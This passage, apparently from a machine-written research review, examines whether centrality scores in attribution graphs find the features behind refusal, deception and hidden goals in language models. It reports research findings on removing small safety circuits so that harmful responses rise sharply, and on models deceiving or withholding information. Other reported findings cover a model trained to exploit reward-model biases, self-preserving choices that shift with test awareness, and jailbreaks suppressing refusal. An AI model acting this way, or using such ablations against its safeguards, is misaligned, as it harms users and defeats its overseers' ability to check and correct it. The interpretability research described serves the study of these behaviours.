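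Suppose forty harm features each add 0.25 to a total, and a chat-format feature, which is also active on harmless requests, adds 1. The total is 11, and the model refuses whenever it is above 5. If later layers use only the total, the chat-format feature has an influence score of about 0.09, and each harm feature has about 0.02. The chat-format feature ranks first, but ablating it leaves a total of 10, and the model still refuses. Ablating any one harm feature leaves 10.75, so no single node is causally important here. Ablating all forty harm features leaves 1, and the model no longer refuses.

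The result depends on how later layers use the signal. If one later feature responds to the total and promotes the refusal by itself, its influence score will be close to 1, and ablating it may well stop the refusal. If thirty later features contribute equally instead, each will have a score of about 0.03. The direction would be the same in both cases, but only the first graph has an obvious central node.

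Later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for sets of directions that all control refusal:

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

The vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights also strengthens refusal. The set of all such mixtures is called a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The refusal features that Lindsey and colleagues found also fell into several loose groups, which fits a cone better than a single direction.

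The direction also varies with what the model is refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven categories of refusal, whose directions typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. The categories share a core of sparse-autoencoder features, and each also has its own features that affect the style of the refusal. The study's interventions test whether the directions are relevant to refusal, which is weaker than showing that refusals pass through them.

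*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates refusals of harmful requests from refusals due to missing knowledge. Adding the direction for either type generally made models refuse more, with the largest effect in Llama models and the smallest in Gemma models. The choice of direction also affected the reason the model gave for refusing.

### What might a convergence point represent?

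A node where many paths meet before a refusal could represent the decision to refuse, but it could also represent harm, a topic or a tone of voice. Its centrality score doesn't show which.

Models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (not the team that studied reasoning errors) that found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction just after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. When the model complies, a harm feature could therefore stay active and even keep a high centrality score in a graph of the model's reply.

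Topic features can also cause refusals. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, the most influential feature behind a model's response to a prompt about hugging was one for sexual content. Such a feature could help explain why a model refuses an innocent request. But it may also affect many answers unrelated to refusal, so changing it could have wide side effects.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest example of tone. In one small model, it broke the refusal direction down into seven features for ways of speaking, including hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology. Only one of the seven promotes the refusal's opening token, which carries the causal effect. That feature ranked fourth by how much more active it was on 147 refusals than on 402 wrong answers.

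This ranking used activations instead of a graph, so it isn't evidence against centrality. A score that follows paths to the opening token might have ranked the right feature first. The result does show that features can accompany a refusal very reliably without doing much to cause it. However, the comparison was with wrong answers, so the finding may not apply to refusals of harmful requests.

### How large is a safety circuit?

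A different approach is to search directly for groups of components that control safe behaviour, without ranking them by position first. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, used optimisation to learn which attention heads and MLP neurons to include. They looked for one set that the model needs in order to avoid harmful responses, and another that is enough to avoid them by itself. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the results were:

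| | Share of heads | Share of neurons | Harmful responses, similar prompts | Harmful responses, different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | All | All | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| Without the necessary set | 3.03% removed | 0.79% removed | 96.9% | 81.5% |
| With only the sufficient set | 0.32% kept | 1.38% kept | 0.0% | 0.0% |

There is fairly strong evidence that a small part of the model is necessary for most of its safe behaviour. Removing that part eliminated most of the safe behaviour but lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test only from 69.7% to 64.2%, so the damage was fairly specific to safety. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3 8B.

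There is still reason for caution because the results don't include a control using random sets of the same size. The optimisation also selected components for the effect of removing them, so it may have found some that don't normally produce refusals but whose removal causes compliance.

The evidence for sufficiency is much weaker because the test counts only harmful responses. A model that wrote nonsense would also score 0%, and a model with more than 98% of its MLP neurons removed might well write nonsense. Yu and colleagues had this problem in the same paper's experiment on backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), where one version of their method reduced both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on maths problems to zero. A better test of sufficiency would check that the reduced model writes coherent refusals and still answers harmless requests.

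The sufficient set is larger than the necessary set, so at least 0.59% of the model's MLP neurons are in the sufficient set but not the necessary one. The necessary set also depends on the kind of component removed. When Yu and colleagues removed only neurons, counting units inside attention layers as neurons, removing 0.32% of them raised harmful responses to 96.1%, while removing only whole attention heads, 8.89% of them, raised harmful responses to just 60.2%.

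None of this shows how much each component matters individually. Removing a whole group can have a large effect even if removing any one member has almost none, as with the community of six neurons that handles "an". Yu and colleagues describe an earlier score, Ships, that measures single heads. It is the average fall in the probability of a refusal when a head is ablated, with any increase counted as zero. It would be useful to test whether a centrality measure predicts this score, although the score leaves out the effect of components that normally prevent refusals, like S in the worked graph.

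Yu and colleagues don't compare their sets with a centrality ranking, though this would be fairly easy for heads. The necessary set contains about 31 of the model's 1,024 heads, so 31 heads chosen at random would include about one head from the set on average (31² / 1,024 ≈ 0.94). If the 31 most central heads included ten or fifteen from the set, that would be good evidence that centrality helps to find components that matter for refusals. Standard attribution graphs have no nodes for heads, so the test would need a graph of connections between heads, like the one Wang built.

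### Which scores have researchers tested on refusals?

Sparse features can have causal effects on refusals. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to refusal in two open chat models. Intervening on those features changed the models' behaviour on several sets of harmful prompts. But sparse autoencoders don't provide edges between features, so this result doesn't show whether a feature's position in a graph predicts its effect.

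*CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on ranking. In a small model, features ranked by path-summed influence affected refusal far more than features ranked by activation. This result and the general tests of influence scores on next-token predictions together give a reason to prefer influence to activation when choosing which refusal features to study first. The *CRaFT* result doesn't show whether influence is a better ranking than activation times gradient.

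An influence ranking also depends on how well its target token represents a refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability of the opening "I can't" as a proxy for refusal in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. In a labelled set of 11,000 responses, about 88% of refusals began this way. In a balanced sample, a randomly chosen refusal scored higher on the proxy than a randomly chosen non-refusal about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

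A feature could therefore be central to the phrase "I can't" without being central to refusing. It might promote the same words when a model admits it doesn't know something. Some refusals begin differently, for example by redirecting the user or helping with only part of a request. Features that drive those refusals could have low centrality in a graph that traces back from "I can't". A good test would score the whole response after each ablation and report the results separately for each kind of refusal.

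The evidence for influence doesn't apply to degree or betweenness, which also count connections unrelated to refusing. Chat-format features probably have many such connections, so they could easily rank near the top on both measures whether the model refuses or complies.

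## Do central nodes drive deception or the pursuit of goals?

There is little evidence either way. One small study compared features' positions in a graph with the effects of steering them on a task labelled as deception, and the result suggests that central features matter more. Nobody seems to have run a similar test for goal pursuit. There is better evidence that particular features affect both behaviours, but researchers mostly chose those features for what they represent, without measuring their centrality.

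### Why are these behaviours harder to trace than refusals?

Researchers can often trace a refusal back from its first token, but a lie may have no single token that identifies it. Suppose a model represents that a file is missing but outputs "Yes, I saved it". The attribution graph for "Yes" includes the features that promoted that word, and many of them would also promote an honest "Yes". The answer is a lie because it conflicts with the model's representation of the file, and no single node represents that conflict.

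Omissions are harder still, because the important fact never becomes an output token. A researcher could trace back from the logit of the missing word, but only after working out which word is missing.

Goals show up as a pattern across many situations. Two models could give the same answer to one prompt for different reasons, and only their answers to other prompts would reveal the difference.

### A small test on keeping secrets

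*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports the test that included graph position. The researchers gave Qwen3 4B, a small open model, 100 prompts, each with a secret word, an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user's request for it. They counted a response as deceptive if the model withheld the word. This definition is loose, because a model that replies "I can't share that" is following an instruction and misleads nobody.

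They started from words such as "private" and "hidden" in the attribution graphs and followed the edges forwards, noting features related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature only if steering it flipped a response, then studied the ten that appeared on the most prompts. To amplify a feature, they added five times its original activation. To suppress it, they subtracted the same amount, which left it at minus four times its normal level, a much more drastic change than ablation.

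Suppressing all ten features made the model reveal the word on every prompt where it had withheld it. Amplifying them made it withhold the word on 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word on half of the prompts where it had withheld it. Amplifying secrecy features should not make the model reveal more, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the model.

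Lim and colleagues next measured each feature's out-degree within the group, which is the number of the ten that it fed into. They ignored edges that appeared on fewer than 30% of prompts. The last column below gives the highest out-degree the feature could have, which is the number of the ten in later layers.

| Feature | Layer | Prompts | Out-degree | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscuring information | 23 | 95 | 6 | 6 |
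| Negation and inability | 23 | 91 | 0 | 6 |
| Secrets/confidentiality | 8 | 86 | 6 | 8 |
| Hide/hidden | 26 | 78 | 0 | 2 |
| Hiding or concealing | 7 | 63 | 3 | 9 |
| Data privacy | 29 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| Masking or delays | 26 | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| Data privacy/secrets | 31 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Darkness and secrecy | 26 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| Negation | 24 | 55 | 0 | 5 |

Suppressing the two hubs, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", together made the model reveal the word every time, against an average of 45.8% across all 28 pairs of the other eight features. Amplifying the hubs made the model withhold the word 17.3% of the time, against 3.7% for the other pairs. Steering the two hubs alone had nearly as much effect as steering all ten features.

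This is encouraging for out-degree, but depth and frequency could explain part of it. A feature in layer 31 had no chance of a high score, and a feature has to be active often for its edges to pass the 30% cut-off. The hubs were the first and third most frequent features. One comparison helps to separate these explanations. "Negation and inability" is in the same layer as "obscuring information" and appeared almost as often, yet it fed into none of the others. Pairing it with "hiding or concealing", in layer 7, gives a pair at almost the same depths as the hubs. If the hubs beat every other pair, as the reported p-values of less than 0.001 imply, they beat that one too. (Coming first out of 29 pairs only justifies a p-value of about 0.03.)

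All ten features had already passed a steering test, so the study doesn't show that out-degree could pick them out from the thousands of features in a graph. It also didn't test influence scores, PageRank or betweenness.

### Does a feature represent deception or cause it?

Most of the features that Lim and colleagues found have labels such as "secret", "hidden" and "privacy". Only two have labels that mention deception, and neither is among the ten they studied. Many of the features they found would presumably be active in an honest conversation about passwords.

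A feature that represents deception as a topic might be active when a model summarises a story about a con artist, whereas a feature that makes the model deceive should change whether its own statements match what the model represents internally. Suppressing the second feature should make a deceptive model more honest without stopping it from discussing con artists.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* shows how much the features behind a model's representation of a concept can differ from those behind its output. For each prompt, the researchers built one graph tracing back from a concept probe and another from the next token, then ablated features that appeared in only one of the graphs. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, ablating the features found only in the probe's graph cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating those found only in the token's graph changed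 the token every time but lowered the probe's score by 0.7. A feature could therefore be central to how a model recognises toxic text and have no effect on what it writes next.

The separation was weaker for truthfulness, which here means whether a statement is true, not whether the model is lying. Ablating the probe-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the token on 25% of prompts. Ablating the features shared by the two graphs lowered the score to 2.9 and changed the token on 67%. The comparison did not include random sets of features, and a changed token may be trivial. Still, it suggests a sensible way to study deception, which is to rank features in a graph that traces back from a deception probe, intervene on them, and measure what the model says.

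Reading something from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. The best probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced the activations at the probed position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

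### A traced answer that misleads

Lindsey and colleagues traced an answer that does give a false impression. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423 and said they had got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine unaided, but it wrote out steps as if it had and gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5 led to 0.8, so the model had worked backwards from the user's answer.

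Inhibiting these features moved the model away from 0.8. Changing the user's suggested answer changed the steps to match. A standard graph worked well here because the misleading part was a single number, but it didn't show why the model relied on the hint, probably because that depends on attention. The researchers inhibited each of the main groups on the path but didn't compare central groups with peripheral ones.

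### Steering deception, personas and awareness of tests

Other research steers models using directions in their activations. These directions have no position in an attribution graph. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares directions from deception that a prompt asks for with those from deception that arises without instructions. The researchers took each direction from either the response or the last token of the prompt, then subtracted it at every token in layers 19 to 32. The table shows how deceptive a judge rated the responses to prompts that didn't ask for deception.

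| Behaviour | Source of direction | No steering | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Instructed, prompt | 49.7 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 14.2 |
| Omission | Instructed, response | 49.7 | 31.8 | 26.3 | 61.1 |
| Omission | Spontaneous, prompt | 49.7 | 25.8 | 14.0 | 23.3 |
| Omission | Spontaneous, response | 49.7 | 37.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |
| Fabrication | Instructed, prompt | 6.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
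| Fabrication | Instructed, response | 6.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Fabrication | Spontaneous, prompt | 6.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Fabrication | Spontaneous, response | 6.2 | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Fabrication | Six random directions | 6.2 | 4.5–7.0 | 4.1–10.5 | 3.1–11.8 |

The weakest steering reduced deception in every case, and for fabrication the reductions were much larger than those from random directions. Stronger steering often made deception worse. Damage to the model explains some of this, since the responses behind the score of 75.4 had a coherence rating of only 56 out of 100, but not all of it, since those behind the score of 20.4 were rated 99. A centrality test that used only strong interventions could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong.

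Directions derived from instructed deception also reduced spontaneous deception. This is some evidence that we can learn about spontaneous deception from artificial tasks, such as keeping a secret word.

Some features affect misalignment much more broadly. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a sparse-autoencoder feature that steered the original model towards misalignment more than any other. In ordinary text, this "toxic persona" feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. So one feature can both represent a kind of character and make the model act like one, and a label that sounds like a topic doesn't rule out a causal role. The paper ranked features by their steering effects, which measure causal importance directly,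 without a graph.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a design that could also be used to test centrality. It amplifies persona features in aligned models to see whether they cause misalignment, and suppresses them in misaligned models to see whether they are necessary for it. It uses the strength that causes the most misalignment while keeping incoherent responses to 10% or less.

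A model might behave better when it represents a situation as a test, which complicates all these measurements. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) aims to steer this awareness in six open models, using directions from linear probes. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how such steering affected self-preservation in two models. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, increasing awareness lowered the rate of self-preserving choices from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing it changed little. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering one way lowered the rate from 33.2% to 22.4%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 27.0%. Because both interventions lowered the rate, the disturbance from steering may itself be the cause, so random directions are an important control here too.

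### A model with a hidden goal

The best evidence on goals comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who used attribution graphs to examine a model that Marks and colleagues had trained for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The model's training data described a fictional study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to exploit the other biases, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models.

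Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on the model and found a feature that represents these biases. It was active on all 100 short chat prompts they tried, whatever the topic, but on only one of the same texts without the chat format. They also found five related features, four of which were active on most of the chat prompts. They then inhibited the bias features in three situations:

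- When someone asks for a poem, the model tends to add a verse about the poem itself. The probability of the added verse fell from about 48% to 12%.
- After listing law schools, the model tends to remind the user to call the emergency services or to vote. In samples of 50 responses, these reminders fell from 42% to 6% and from 56% to 0%.
- When someone asks for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model says "Chocolate". It switched to "vegetables".

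The bias features clearly affect behaviour in several situations, including the verse and the emergency calls, which the model was not directly trained on. In the graphs, they receive input from chat-format features and combine with features for poetry or law to promote the odd additions. But nobody calculated their centrality or compared them with other features at similar depths.

The soup example suggests that an influence score could badly underrate the bias features. The path from these features to "Chocolate" was weak, and most of the support came from features for recipes in general. Suppose the recipe features contribute 10 to the chocolate logit and the bias features contribute 1, while the logit for "vegetables" is 10.5. The bias features have an influence of 1/11 (about 0.09), but ablating them lowers the chocolate logit from 11 to 10 and changes the answer to "vegetables". The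 real experiment pushed the features below zero, so its effect may have been larger than that of an ablation.

Hidden goals also need a different comparison from refusals. This hidden goal's features are active in almost every chat, so comparing activations between chat prompts could remove them along with the chat-format features. Comparing the model with a version from before it learned the goal would be better.

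### Planned words

Rhyming is a simpler example of working towards an outcome. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced back from "rabbit" and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

Steering these features changed the rhyme only when the researchers did it at the line break. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" there in 25 other poems, the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time, often rewriting the whole line to fit. The same "rabbit" features also helped produce the earlier word "like". A feature's position in the text therefore mattered a great deal, but position is different from centrality in the graph. The researchers found features for planned words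 in only about half of the poems they studied.

Hanna and Ameisen turned this kind of result into two criteria for planning. The model must represent a future word, and that representation must cause it to produce the word later (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write words that lead up to the future word (backward planning). A model that says "an" because it represents "accountant" meets both criteria if it then says "accountant".

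In their test of choosing between "a" and "an", the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. As a control for their experiments on planning features, they multiplied the activations of equal numbers of random features by five, which didn't improve the models' choices.

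When the planning features could affect the output only directly, their effects were much weaker, so most of their influence travelled through other features. This favours centrality scores that follow whole paths over those that look only at direct edges. There were about as many planning features when the right answer was "a", but changing them had almost no effect. Models lean towards "a" anyway, so the extra support probably wasn't needed. A feature can therefore have a path to the output without the model depending on it.

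Longer plans were rarer. In tests on rhyming couplets, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for another. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its ordinary rhymes. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme didn't make that rhyme any easier to reach, so the model showed forward planning without clear backward planning. Planning a rhyme is some way short of pursuing a goal over a long conversation, though these models are small by current standards.

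Without a direct test, we can infer only that graphs help researchers find groups of features that matter for particular steps in a deceptive or goal-directed answer. Influence scores predict how ablation changes next-token probabilities, so they will probably help when the behaviour appears in a single token, as in the cosine example. We have much less reason to trust them when the behaviour spans a whole response.

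### Following influence across a whole response

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, link attributions across generated text in a graph whose nodes are tokens or sentences rather than internal features. They first measure how much each earlier piece of text affects each later one, for example by deleting a sentence and recording how much less likely the later text becomes. They then set negative effects to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each piece add up to 1. If $A$ holds these shares, the total influence is $A(I-A)^{-1}$, which adds up paths in the same way as the influence score. Suppose an answer gets 0.2 of its influence from one prompt sentence and 0.8 from a sentence of the model's reasoning, and the reasoning sentence gets 0.25 from the same prompt sentence and 0.75 from a second one. The first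 prompt sentence has a total influence of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 on the answer, and the second has 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Counting only direct effects would put the second sentence's influence at 0.

Walker and Ewetz tested the scores by removing prompt sentences in order of influence and measuring how quickly the original output became less likely. On maths problems, the linked scores beat the direct ones in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average. But setting negative effects to zero hides any sentence that made the output less likely, such as an honesty instruction that the model ignored. When they relaxed this rule, the explanations became less accurate.

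We could rank internal features in a similar way by joining the graphs for each generated token. In a standard graph, a backward walk ends when it reaches a token's embedding. If the model wrote that token itself, the walk could continue from the output node that produced it. Let $F_{kv}$ be the influence of feature $v$ on generated token $k$ in that token's own graph, and let $T_{kj}$ be the influence of an earlier generated token $j$. The total influence is then

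$$R = F + TF + T^2F + \cdots = (I-T)^{-1}F$$

If a feature has a direct influence of 0.5 on the first word and 0.1 on the second, and the first word has an influence of 0.4 on the second, the feature's total influence on the second is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. For deception, the calculation could start from a direction that represents the behaviour rather than from a token, as Hanna and Ameisen suggest for hidden goals that don't produce a single word that reveals them.

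Such a graph would take a lot of compute. With about a hundred active features at each position, a 200-token response adds 20,000 feature nodes, each of which needs a backward pass. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by tracing only selected tokens in each sentence. It discards tokens that the model was nearly certain about, then favours those whose replacement most changes the text that follows. It uses the graphs to detect written reasoning that doesn't match the model's computation, and doesn't rank features. This selection could also miss plans, because Claude 3.5 Haiku stored its rhyme at a line break in a poem, which is often easy to predict and so might be discarded.

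The linked score would still be an approximation because models output whole words. If ablating a feature lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, many responses will stay the same and others will be completely different. Researchers would need to generate several responses after each ablation and judge each one. Testing 100 features on 50 prompts, with 20 responses each, would require 100,000 responses.
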